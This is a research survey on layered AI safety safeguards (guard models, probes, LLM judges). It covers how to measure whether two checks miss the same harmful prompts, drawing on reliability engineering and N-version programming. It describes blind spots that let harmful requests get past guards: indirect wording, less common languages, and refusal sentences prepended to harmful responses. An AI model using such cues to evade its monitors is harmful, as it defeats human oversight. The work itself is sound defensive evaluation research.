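Explicit requests often name the harm, so their vocabulary can help identify them as harmful. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with over 98% accuracy on familiar datasets, but a simple classifier based on word counts usually exceeded 95%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled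 Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports 29% to 42% for similar prompts. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing harm words reduced probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, meaning they almost always ranked harmful prompts below harmless ones.

*Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) found that guard models also depend on keywords associated with the labels in their training data. The problem seems less severe for the guards Karne tested, which flagged 0% to 4% of XSTest at their usual thresholds.

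Refusals and safety classifiers may also both depend on the language of a request. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text but only 43.9% in languages with little. For classifiers, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compared five open moderation systems with native speakers in eleven languages. The systems fell short of the speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language.

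Researchers disagree about whether probes could fill this gap. Aziz and colleagues found that the models' activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the languages where refusals failed. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, reply that the harmless prompts in that test were too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, their English-trained probe's AUROC was 0.997 in English but 0.79 in Swahili and 0.56 in Amharic. Their paper describes the harmful half of this test inconsistently, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

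Less common languages do not weaken every check. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training text. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), changing the language reduced the recall of five small guards by only about one percentage point on average, though the effect varied by guard. To show that language is a cue refusals and classifiers share, researchers would need to test both on the same translated requests, as Karne did for explicitness.

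### Training on matched wording

If a guard treats wording as evidence of harm, training it on several wordings of each request should weaken that association. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard in several ways on 450 of the 647 requests, kept the other 197 for testing, and adjusted each version to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The table shows the share of test prompts that each version flagged. The last column shows average recall over 24 sets of harmful prompts from other sources.

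| Training examples | Indirect requests Gemma answered | Harmless indirect prompts | Harmless XSTest prompts | Other harmful sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24% | under 1% | under 1% | 44% |
| Original harmful requests and ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | under 1% | 14% | 46% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0% | 10% | 33% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings and ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16% | 11% | 64% |
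| Harmful and harmless prompts in three wordings | 89% | 1% | 9% | 55% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | 2% | 8% | 44% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts in three wordings, plus harmless prompts with harm words and a penalty | 88% | 1% | 5% | 52% |

Training on the original requests helped somewhat. Adding the other two wordings of each harmful request raised recall on the answered requests to 98%, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. Most of the indirectly worded prompts in its training data were labeled "unsafe", so it had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. When Karne also supplied harmless prompts in all three wordings, this false-positive rate fell to 1% and recall fell to 89%.

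All the fine-tuned versions still flagged more XSTest prompts than the original guard. A common remedy is to add hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. This barely reduced the number of XSTest prompts flagged, and recall on the other harmful sets fell back to 44%. On requests framed with persuasive arguments, recall dropped from 36% to 4%. A guard trained with the same hard negatives but without the matched wordings caught only 4% of the answered indirect requests.

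OR-Bench prompts are often indirect and close to harmful subjects, and all of them are labeled "safe". Karne concludes that training on them taught the guard to discount indirect wording. With matched wordings, recall on the held-out requests stayed at 91% and the damage showed only on the outside test sets, so a developer without outside tests would have concluded that the hard negatives did no damage.

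A defence trained without harmless look-alikes can learn to reject harmless text that has the form of an attack, as *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes. Matched examples don't always prevent false positives, though. In earlier work on hate speech, *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) found that some training on minimally edited pairs made classifiers flag more harmless posts that mentioned identity groups.

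The last version in the table added harmless prompts containing harm words, again in three wordings, and a penalty for changing the original guard's verdicts on harmless text. This lowered the false-positive rate on XSTest from 9% to 5%, but also lowered recall on persuasive requests from 36% to 23%. The same method raised Llama Guard 3's recall on the answered requests from 5% to 90%, but also raised its false-positive rate on XSTest from 2% to 13%.

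The figures near 90% probably overstate the benefit. The same language model, with the same instructions, wrote the indirect versions for both training and testing, so the guards may have learned that model's style. On the other harmful sets, which are a stricter test, matched wording still gave a useful gain, raising Qwen3Guard's recall from 44% to between 52% and 55% at the same false-positive rate.

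### Shared red-team data as a possible source

Karne identifies a cue that refusals and classifiers share, but does not show that they acquired it from the same red-team data. A shared origin is plausible, since only 14 of the 647 original requests were worded indirectly, and developers who train and test on public collections like these would see few such requests. The fine-tuning results also show that the wording of the examples under each label can create or remove a shortcut. But developers who collected their data separately could also all end up with mostly blunt requests.

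The pair results give a rough test of whether shared training data increases joint misses. WildGuard's developers trained it on a dataset called WildGuardMix, and Karne used the same dataset for the two probes and Latent Guard. When WildGuard was paired with each of these three checks, both missed the same request 15 to 19 more times than expected if their misses were independent. When it was paired with each of the other three guards, the excess was 9 to 23. Shared data therefore made no clear difference, although the uncertainty is large and the other guards may have been trained on similar material.

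The evidence of a link to training data is better for a different cue, refusal phrases. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined guards that read a model's responses. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled harmless. In GR-Train, the training set for the GuardReasoner family of guards, this is true of all but 114 of 19,750 refusals. A guard trained on either set could learn to treat any refusal phrase as a sign of safety.

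The researchers added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. For 38% of the responses, at least one of three such sentences changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless, compared with under 1% for unrelated sentences. The figures for two GuardReasoner models were 16% and 22%. For two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it, they were 5% to 6%, about the same as for unrelated sentences on those guards. Aegis 2.0 includes a wider variety of safe responses, which may explain the difference. The guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods, so training the same model on each dataset would be a firmer test.

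## Statistics for whether two checks fail together

To measure whether two checks fail together, a developer needs both checks' verdicts on the same harmful cases. Developers often lack these verdicts, either because they tested the checks on different data or because one check stopped most of the cases before they reached the other. Developers who have the verdicts can summarise the overlap between failures with several statistics, and some make the same pair look much more strongly correlated than others do.

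### Getting both verdicts on every case

Measuring whether two safeguards fail together requires testing both on the same prompts, not just on the same harmful goals. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the attacker searched for a new prompt against each safeguard in turn. A prompt shaped to get past a filter for odd-looking text may not help against a guard model. Such a search shows which goals an attacker can reach despite each safeguard, but not whether any single prompt gets past two of them. An earlier version of the paper incorrectly described defences that "fail on the same inputs" when the inputs differed. The later version also scores all seven safeguards, and the model with no safeguard, on the same 800 prompts.

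A working pipeline doesn't record much of this information because it usually stops at the first block. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 harmful prompts through check A and then check B. A blocks 900, so B receives only the other 100 and misses 60 of them. The log gives the correct joint miss rate, 6%, but contains no verdicts from B on the 900 blocked prompts. B appears to miss 60% of harmful prompts, although it might have caught nearly all of the 900. The developer also can't predict how many harmful prompts would get through if A were retrained or removed.

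The developer can recover the missing verdicts by running every check on every case and recording the results. This is simple in a test, because there are no users to protect. On live traffic, the pipeline can block requests as before while the other checks run in parallel and only record their verdicts. This uses more computing but doesn't change what users receive. People still have to label the conversations that no check flagged.

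Output checks need more care because a blocked request has no answer for them to read, but the developer can let the model write an answer and withhold it. If the model refuses, there is no harmful answer to catch or miss, so an output classifier's miss rate covers only the requests that the model answers. Some safeguards also rewrite the prompt or add instructions to it, so each check should start from the original prompt. Otherwise, B's result will partly depend on what A did.

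Saving each check's score as well as its verdict lets the developer try other thresholds later. It also helps to save the version of the model that gave them. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that a different version from the one requested had answered 50 of the 112 batches sent to one LLM judge.

### A worked example

Suppose the developer reruns the 1,000 harmful prompts with both checks in parallel. A misses 100, B misses 150, and both miss 60.

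| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A catches | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The halted pipeline recorded only the top row of the table and the total of the row below it. All the statistics in this section are calculated from the table's four counts, so if a developer publishes those counts, readers can calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

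The table should contain only harmful cases. If it also included harmless ones, the verdicts of two accurate checks would be strongly correlated even if their misses were independent, because both checks would be right on most cases. False positives need a separate table, where overlap is an advantage. If A flags 20 of 1,000 harmless prompts, B flags 30 and they share 10, the pair flags 40 instead of the 50 it would flag with no overlap.

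The next table compares the example with two other cases in which the individual miss rates of A and B are unchanged. In the last column, B misses everything that A misses.

| Statistic | Independent misses | Worked example | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint miss rate | 1.5% | 6% | 10% |
| B's miss rate on the prompts A misses | 15% | 60% | 100% |
| Ratio to independence | 1.0 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
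| φ | 0 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 13.5 | Infinite |
| Yule's Q | 0 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers | 2 | 1.34 | 1.10 |

### Conditional miss rate and ratio to independence

The conditional miss rate is the share of one check's misses that the other also misses:

B's miss rate on A's misses = 60 / 100 = 60%

The share of A's misses that B also misses is the most useful number for deciding whether to add B to a pipeline that already has A. Here it is 60%, so B would stop 40 of the 100 harmful prompts that A lets through, compared with 85 if their misses were independent. The share in the other direction is 40%, because A misses 60 of the 150 harmful prompts that B misses.

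To tell whether failures are correlated, the developer has to compare the conditional miss rate with B's miss rate on all harmful prompts, which is 15% here. A high conditional rate isn't enough by itself, because if B missed 60% of all harmful prompts, it would miss 60% of A's misses even under independence.

The ratio to independence makes that comparison in one number. If a is A's miss rate, b is B's and j is the joint miss rate, then:

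ratio = j / (a × b) = 0.06 / (0.10 × 0.15) = 4.0

Four times as many harmful prompts get through as the multiplication argument predicts. This ratio of actual to predicted misses is a good measure of how wrong the argument was for a particular pair of checks, but a poor way to compare pairs, because it can't exceed one divided by the larger miss rate. If two checks each miss half of all harmful prompts, the ratio can't be above 2 even if they miss exactly the same ones, while for two checks that each miss 1% it could reach 100.

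### φ and its maximum

φ is the ordinary correlation coefficient, applied to two records that contain only ones (missed) and zeros (caught):

φ = (j − ab) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)) = 0.045 / 0.107 = 0.42

φ is 0 if the checks' misses are independent and negative if the checks tend to miss different prompts. If the checks have miss rates a and b, their joint miss rate is ab + φ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)), so a developer who knows φ and the two miss rates can calculate it exactly. A φ of 0.42 does not mean that the checks share 42% of their misses.

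φ can reach 1 only if the two checks have the same miss rate. B misses 50 more prompts than A, so at least 50 of B's misses can't be shared. With a as the smaller miss rate, the limit is:

greatest possible φ = √(a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))) = √(0.085 / 0.135) = 0.79

The example is therefore a little over halfway to the greatest possible overlap (0.42 / 0.79 = 0.53). Comparing raw values of φ across pairs can mislead when some pairs have more unequal miss rates than others.

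φ is also unstable when misses are rare. The guard model in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* failed on about 3 of 100 harmful goals in each of three repeated runs of one attack. The correlations between runs were 0.656, 0.656 and 0.313. Two runs with three failures each give a φ of 0.656 if they share two failures and 0.313 if they share one, so a single case could account for the whole difference.

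### Odds ratio and Yule's Q

When A misses a prompt, the odds that B also misses it are 60 to 40, or 1.5. When A catches a prompt, the odds that B misses it are 90 to 810, or 0.11. The odds ratio divides the first figure by the second:

odds ratio = (60 × 810) / (40 × 90) = 13.5

The odds ratio, unlike φ and the ratio to independence, has no ceiling that depends on the miss rates. This makes it useful for checking whether an association persists within groups of cases, such as separate languages or kinds of harm, where the miss rates may differ a lot. But it is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. B misses 60% of the prompts that A misses and 10% of those that A catches, so B is six times as likely to miss a prompt if A has missed it, although the odds ratio is 13.5.

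Yule's Q converts the odds ratio to a scale from −1 to 1:

Q = (odds ratio − 1) / (odds ratio + 1) = 12.5 / 14.5 = 0.86

Q shows the direction of an association and is convenient for ranking pairs, but its values are much higher than φ's on the same data. It also reaches 1 whenever all of one check's misses are also missed by the other. If A misses a single prompt and B misses that prompt and 149 others, Q is 1 even though the checks share only one miss. The odds ratio is then infinite, so the reader can at least tell that one of the four counts is zero.

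### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang proposes a statistic that expresses a set of checks as a number of independent ones. It uses the geometric mean of the miss rates, which for two checks is g = √(ab), or 12.2% here:

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln j / ln g = ln 0.06 / ln 0.122 = 1.34

Together, A and B catch as many harmful prompts as 1.34 independent checks that each miss 12.2% of them. If A and B were independent, this number would be 2.

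Complete overlap doesn't usually bring the result down to 1. The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, so the lowest possible value is:

floor = ln 0.10 / ln 0.122 = 1.10

The floor rises as the miss rates grow further apart. Yang therefore reports it next to the result and calculates how far the result lies along the range from the floor to full independence. For A and B, that is (1.34 − 1.10) / (2 − 1.10), or 27%.

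This statistic suits a developer who wants to know whether a second layer counts as nearly a full extra layer. It doesn't measure how good the layers are. A check that misses 80% of harmful prompts, independently of its partner, scores a perfect 2 but stops only one in five of the prompts its partner misses. If the two checks never miss the same prompt, the formula requires the logarithm of zero, so the developer can give only a lower bound.

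### The beta factor in reliability engineering

K. N. Fleming introduced the beta factor in 1975 to measure common-cause failures in redundant equipment, such as when a technician miscalibrates both of a pair of pressure sensors. It divides each component's failure rate into an independent part and a common-cause part:

β = common-cause failure rate / total failure rate

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, interpret the beta factor as either the share of a component's failures that have a common cause or the probability that a given failure has one. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) reports that the beta-factor model is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems.

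Common causes can account for most of the risk even when β is small. Suppose two identical sensors each have a 1% chance of failing undetected between tests, one working sensor is enough, and β is 10%. Rausand and Lundteigen's formula gives an average chance of about 0.053% that neither sensor works when needed, and about 95% of that comes from common causes.

The conditional miss rate is the nearest equivalent for safety checks, but it also counts prompts that both checks miss by coincidence. Suppose a common cause makes A and B miss some prompts together, and their other misses are independent. In the worked example, the common cause then accounts for about 56 of the 60 joint misses and coincidence for the other 4, so β is 56% for A and 37% for B. When components have unequal failure rates, engineers often use the geometric mean of the rates, which here gives a single β of 45%. Rausand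 and Lundteigen warn that using the geometric mean can be unrealistic if the rates differ by more than a factor of ten.

Two LLM judges that Yang tested shared about half of their misses. IEC 61508 assigns much lower values for shared failures, from 1% to 10% for sensors and from 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that process their signals. These values come from a checklist of 37 questions on topics such as physical separation and staff training, and Rausand and Lundteigen note that its scores seem somewhat arbitrary. Engineers rely on such checklists partly because, as *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) explains, they usually have plenty of data on single failures and very little on joint ones. AI developers can measure joint failures directly by running thousands of harmful prompts through their checks and counting those that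 more than one check misses.

The analogy is weaker when someone is attacking the system. Sensors fail at unpredictable times, but an attacker can exploit a shared blind spot repeatedly. Both checks would then fail together far more often than the β measured on a test set implies.

### Three or more checks

The standard beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every component at once, so adding a third sensor doesn't reduce that part of the risk. Rausand and Lundteigen describe one less pessimistic version, which assumes by default that when a common cause has disabled two components, it disables a third only half of the time.

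Pairwise statistics do not fully determine the joint miss rate of three checks. Suppose a third check, C, misses 120 of the 1,000 prompts and shares 50 misses with A and 50 with B. The number of prompts that all three miss could be anywhere from 10 to 50, so the joint miss rate could be anywhere from 1% to 5% with the same pairwise results.

The developer can find the true figure by extending the rule for two checks:

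joint miss rate = (A's miss rate) × (B's miss rate on A's misses) × (C's miss rate on prompts that both A and B miss)

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a paper on AI agents, applies the same rule to the chance that three safety layers all work. Multiplying its illustrative conditional success rates gives 85.7%, compared with 78.7% for the ordinary rates. According to the paper, estimating how often all three layers fail together requires complete records of each run.

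### How many harmful cases a test needs

A joint miss rate of 6% from 1,000 prompts is an estimate, and the usual exact method for giving it a confidence interval is Clopper-Pearson. The 95% interval contains every true rate at which a count at least as high as the one observed, and a count at least as low, would each occur more than 2.5% of the time. The method works even for very small counts, where simpler formulas become unreliable. For 60 joint misses in 1,000 prompts, the interval runs from 4.6% to 7.7%, well above the 1.5% expected if the two checks failed independently. For 6 in 100, it runs from 2.2% to 12.6%.

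Other statistics need their own intervals. The odds ratio of 13.5 has an approximate 95% interval from 8.6 to 21. For φ or multiplication-equivalent layers, the developer can use a bootstrap, which resamples the same prompts with replacement thousands of times and recalculates the statistic each time. The bootstrap can't give a useful interval when there are no joint misses, because every new sample will also have none.

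Two checks can have a substantial joint miss rate even if a test finds no harmful case that both miss. If the true joint miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint misses in n independent harmful cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of roughly 3/n. To claim a joint miss rate below 0.1% at this confidence level, a developer therefore needs about 3,000 harmful cases with no joint misses, or about 4,700 with one.

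The less often two checks miss, the more harmful cases it takes to test whether they fail together. Two checks that each miss 1% of harmful cases would have a joint miss rate of 0.01% if they were independent, and showing this directly would take about 30,000 cases. Those cases must also be distinct. If the developer makes 3,000 prompts by rewording 100 originals, both checks may give much the same verdicts on all the versions of one original, and the upper bound on the joint miss rate will then be closer to 3% than to the 0.1% that 3,000 distinct prompts would give. The test set also gives no bound for kinds of attack it leaves out, however many cases it has.

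The number of cases that one check misses can matter more than the total number of cases. On one of Yang's three test sets, a layer of fixed rules and each LLM judge had no joint misses in 129 harmful cases. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the joint miss rate. But the rule layer missed only about 8 of the cases, so only those 8 could have shown whether a judge shared its misses. A judge that misses 30% of the cases the rule layer misses would still catch all 8 about 6% of the time.

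### Why no significant correlation isn't independence

Researchers often apply Fisher's exact test to the four counts. It gives the probability of an overlap at least as unlikely as the observed one if the misses were independent. A small probability is evidence of dependence, but a large one may only mean that there were too few misses to detect dependence.

Suppose check A misses 10 of 200 harmful prompts, check B misses 20, and both miss 3. If the misses were independent, we would expect only one joint miss, so three times as many harmful prompts get through. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.065, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. A developer who reported "no significant correlation" and then multiplied the miss rates would predict a joint miss rate of 0.5% after observing 1.5%. With a very large test set, even a trivial excess over the expected number of joint misses becomes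 significant.

To support a claim of independence, the developer needs an equivalence test, which means deciding beforehand how much dependence is small enough to ignore, then showing that the whole interval lies within that limit. Yang tried this on the four pairs that combined the rule layer with an LLM judge, none of which had a significant correlation. The limit was an odds ratio between 0.5 and 2, and none of the pairs met it. For three of them, the interval would have been too wide even if the measured odds ratio had been exactly 1. One interval ran from 0.31 to 10.

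Yang also tried a looser limit, a φ between −0.30 and 0.30, which all four pairs passed. A pair of LLM judges with an odds ratio of 8.5 also passed, although their misses were clearly related. Yang had planned this comparison in advance and rejected the looser limit because of the result. Yang concluded that the tests had detected no correlation between the rule layer and the judges, but had not established independence.

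For most decisions, a developer only needs to show that the upper end of the interval for the joint miss rate is below the rate they will accept. They don't need to establish independence, because two checks with somewhat correlated misses can meet that requirement, and two independent checks can fail it if they are weak.

### Thresholds

Some classifiers produce a score and flag a prompt only if the score reaches a threshold. The developer's choice of threshold affects how much the classifier's misses overlap with another check's. Suppose B flags too many harmless requests, so the developer raises B's threshold. B now misses 300 of the 1,000 harmful prompts, including 90 of the 100 that A misses.

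| Statistic | B misses 150 | B misses 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint miss rate | 6% | 9% |
| B's miss rate on the prompts A misses | 60% | 90% |
| Ratio to independence | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| φ | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| φ as a share of its maximum | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Odds ratio | 13.5 | 29.6 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers (floor) | 1.34 (1.10) | 1.37 (1.31) |

B now stops only 10 of the prompts that A lets through, down from 40. The ratio to independence has improved, φ has hardly changed, and the pair appears equivalent to slightly more independent layers than before. A developer who watched only those three numbers could think the change had done no harm. The conditional miss rate, the joint miss rate, and the distance between the layer count and its floor all show the loss.

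Thresholds can also produce a perfect correlation that has nothing to do with how the checks work. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* set a text filter and a probe to block 1% of ordinary instructions. Neither then blocked any of the 800 shared attack prompts, and their failures had a φ of 1.000. The paper counted a failure whenever a harmful answer got through, so both checks had the same failures as the unprotected model. It recommends always scoring the unprotected model on the same prompts, which makes such cases easy to spot. If a failure had meant not flagging the prompt, both checks would have failed on all 800 prompts and φ would have been undefined, because the formula would divide by zero.

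### Verdicts that send a case to human review

Some checks can allow a request, block it, or send it to a person for review. Whether sending it for review counts as a catch depends on whether the request is then stopped. Suppose that 50 of the 850 harmful prompts originally counted as B's catches were sent for review, and that A missed 30 of those 50. If reviewers stop all 50, the pair's joint miss rate stays at 6%. If nobody reviews them and they go through, B misses 200 prompts, 90 of which A also misses. The joint miss rate is then 9%, and φ rises from 0.42 to 0.58.

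Yang found that five conclusions reversed depending on whether sending an action to review counted as a catch or a miss. A judge based on GPT-5.5 sent 47 of 560 harmful agent actions to review, while the other checks sent between 2 and 17. Its miss rate was 1.4%, by far the lowest of the judges, when reviews counted as catches, and 9.8% when they counted as misses. Counting reviews as misses also raised its correlations with the other three judges, from a range of 0.15 to 0.25 to at least 0.33. The judge had seemed to catch 21 actions that the other three all missed, but 8 of those were reviews. In all five reversals, the judge looked better when reviews counted as catches.

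Yang had no data on human reviewers, so reported every result both ways. A developer with reviewers can treat them as another check and record their verdicts. If they stopped 24 of the 30 prompts that A missed and B sent to them, the joint miss rate would be 6.6%. The number stopped should be measured with reviewers working at their normal pace and the harmful prompts mixed in with the harmless ones that B also sends them.

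## Why checks built separately still fail on the same inputs

Two checks can miss many of the same requests even if their developers share no data, because some harmful requests are harder to recognise than others. Software engineers worked out the same principle in the 1980s while studying N-version programming. In this method, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. Supporters hoped that programs written separately would fail independently.

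### The difficulty model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separately built programs are unlikely to fail independently. Applied to safety checks, their model starts with all the checks that a given development process could have produced. Different staff, examples or training runs would each have led to a slightly different classifier. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of these possible checks that miss it.

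Suppose two developers each build a check in this way, without influencing each other. On a particular input x, each check has a chance θ(x) of missing, so the chance that both miss it is θ(x)². The joint miss rate is the average of θ(x)² over all harmful inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives:

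joint miss rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The average of θ is the expected miss rate of each check, so the first term is what the joint miss rate would be if the checks failed independently. Variance is never negative, so the actual joint miss rate can't be lower than this, and the two are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

In the following example, a tenth of harmful inputs are much harder than the rest.

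| Harmful inputs | Share of inputs | Each check misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Harder | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 6.8% | 2.5% |

Multiplying the two miss rates of 6.8% gives a joint miss rate of 0.46%, less than a fifth of the true rate. The checks' misses are independent within each group and correlated only when the groups are mixed. An input that the first check misses has a 74% chance of being one of the harder ones, so the chance that the second check also misses it rises from 6.8% to 37%.

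Adding checks helps less than it would if they failed independently. A third check built in the same way lowers the joint miss rate to 1.3%, compared with the 0.03% predicted under independence. The problem remains even when failure rates are low. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on 0.02% of inputs on average, with no input causing more than a tenth of the possible programs to fail. It would take 17 such programs to get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, compared with five if they failed independently.

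When a panel of LLM judges grades by majority vote, it can do worse than a single judge on the hardest inputs. If 60% of possible judges miss a certain kind of harmful answer, a panel of three misses it 65% of the time and a panel of five 68% of the time.

These results are averages over the checks that developers could have built. A particular pair may do better or worse, and the two checks may even miss entirely different inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that engineers can rarely estimate θ for a new program, because they would need many separately written versions of it. AI developers can estimate it more easily, since they can retrain a small classifier many times on different samples of data. But this would show only which inputs are difficult for classifiers built by that method.

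### Deliberately different designs

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and covariance replaces variance:

joint miss rate = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

Covariance, unlike variance, can be negative. This happens when inputs that are harder than average for one method tend to be easier than average for the other. Both methods then fail on the same input less often than independence would predict.

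Suppose check A misses half of the indirectly worded requests, check B misses half of the requests in less common languages, and each misses 2% of everything else. If each of these groups makes up 10% of harmful requests and they don't overlap, each check still misses 6.8% overall, but only 0.23% of harmful requests get past both. That is about half the rate we would expect if their misses were independent, and about a tenth of the rate in the first example.

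Even a little shared difficulty can cancel this advantage. If each check missed another 2% of requests, taken from the easy group, half the time, the joint miss rate would rise to 0.73%, above the 0.60% expected if the checks were independent. A developer who wants negative covariance therefore has to find two designs with opposite weaknesses and make sure that almost no requests are hard for both.

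Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental data. It was positive for programs that people had written separately and negative in an experiment with deliberately inserted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the latter experiment "rather a contrived one" and see no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real system.

Using different designs can still be worthwhile when the covariance is positive. The expected joint miss rate of a mixed pair is never higher than the average of the rates for a pair of the first design and a pair of the second. But a mixed pair can be worse than two separately built checks of the better design. If B missed half of all harmful requests regardless of type, its misses would be independent of A's, but the pair's joint miss rate would be 3.4%, compared with 2.5% for two checks like those in the first example.

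### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and 15 worked examples, and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

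The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a heavily tested reference program. Twenty-three of the programs were correct on more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently. The excess was about 100 standard deviations. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

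Shared teaching at one university can't explain this, because every common fault the researchers found in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. One such fault was forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every case where the second did. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers to a questionnaire about which parts they had found hardest.

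Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem were harder than others, as in the difficulty model. They also suggested that ordinary testing removes faults peculiar to one program more easily than misconceptions that many programmers share. If so, two teams that each debug their safety checks thoroughly could have fewer misses but share a larger proportion of them.

### The dispute over the experiment

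Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students strongly criticized the result. They argued that the student programs came from a casual process and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) treats diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules for isolating the teams as part of the method. The critics also cited their own experiment with six programs, which had only one identical pair among the 82 faults found before acceptance.

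In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code had made their programs fail on the same inputs. The same applies to safety checks. If one classifier misses a request because of the language it is written in and another misses it because of its topic, the request gets past both.

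They added that the critics' experiment had not tested whether programs failed independently. The experiment's 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. A later NASA experiment is harder for the critics to dismiss, because one of them took part and its development method was close to the one they favoured. It used 20 programs from four universities, and its results were also inconsistent with independent failures.

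Redundancy still helped on average in both experiments. According to the reply, a majority vote of three programs reduced the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004% in the original experiment and from 0.6% to 0.02% in NASA's. But Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three in the original experiment were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### The repetition with coding agents

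In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test code. They used the original specification and paired 23 models from several developers with three programming languages, which gave 69 combinations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests and went on to a million random cases, and 27 of those programs never failed.

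Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio of 3.7 understates how strongly failures were correlated among the typical failing programs, because one very poor program failed 10,469 times and chance overlaps with it account for about 85 of the 115 expected cases. Within each programming language, the ratio was between 17 and 155.

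Changing the coding agent or the language often made no difference to which cases a program failed on. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs had failures, 87 failed on exactly the same cases (φ = 1). The main cause was a geometry mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle passing through all three points. When the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle can contain them.

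Majority voting again helped on average. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. The worst group failed on 419 cases, far fewer than the worst single program. But the share with no failures rose only from 56% of programs to 68% of groups, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs make.

The original experiment is better evidence than the one with coding agents that correlated failures don't require shared training data, because people wrote its programs. The models behind the coding agents probably learned from much of the same public code, so they could have picked up the faulty shortcut from it. Both experiments also gave every programmer the same specification. The equivalent for safety checks is the policy that defines harmful content. If the policy is unclear about a certain kind of request,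 two teams may both label such requests "safe" even if they collect their examples separately.

### Telling difficulty from shared red-team data

Correlated failures are not enough to show that two safety checks share red-team data, because checks trained on separate data usually have correlated failures too.

Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, supply a way to describe what sharing adds. They extended the difficulty model to programs that developers debug with a set of tests, and pointed out that two programs debugged together may no longer fail independently even on a single fixed input. Red-team data can have the same effect on checks. If two checks learn from one dataset, then for each input:

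chance that both miss x = θ(x)² + variance, across possible datasets, in the chance of missing x

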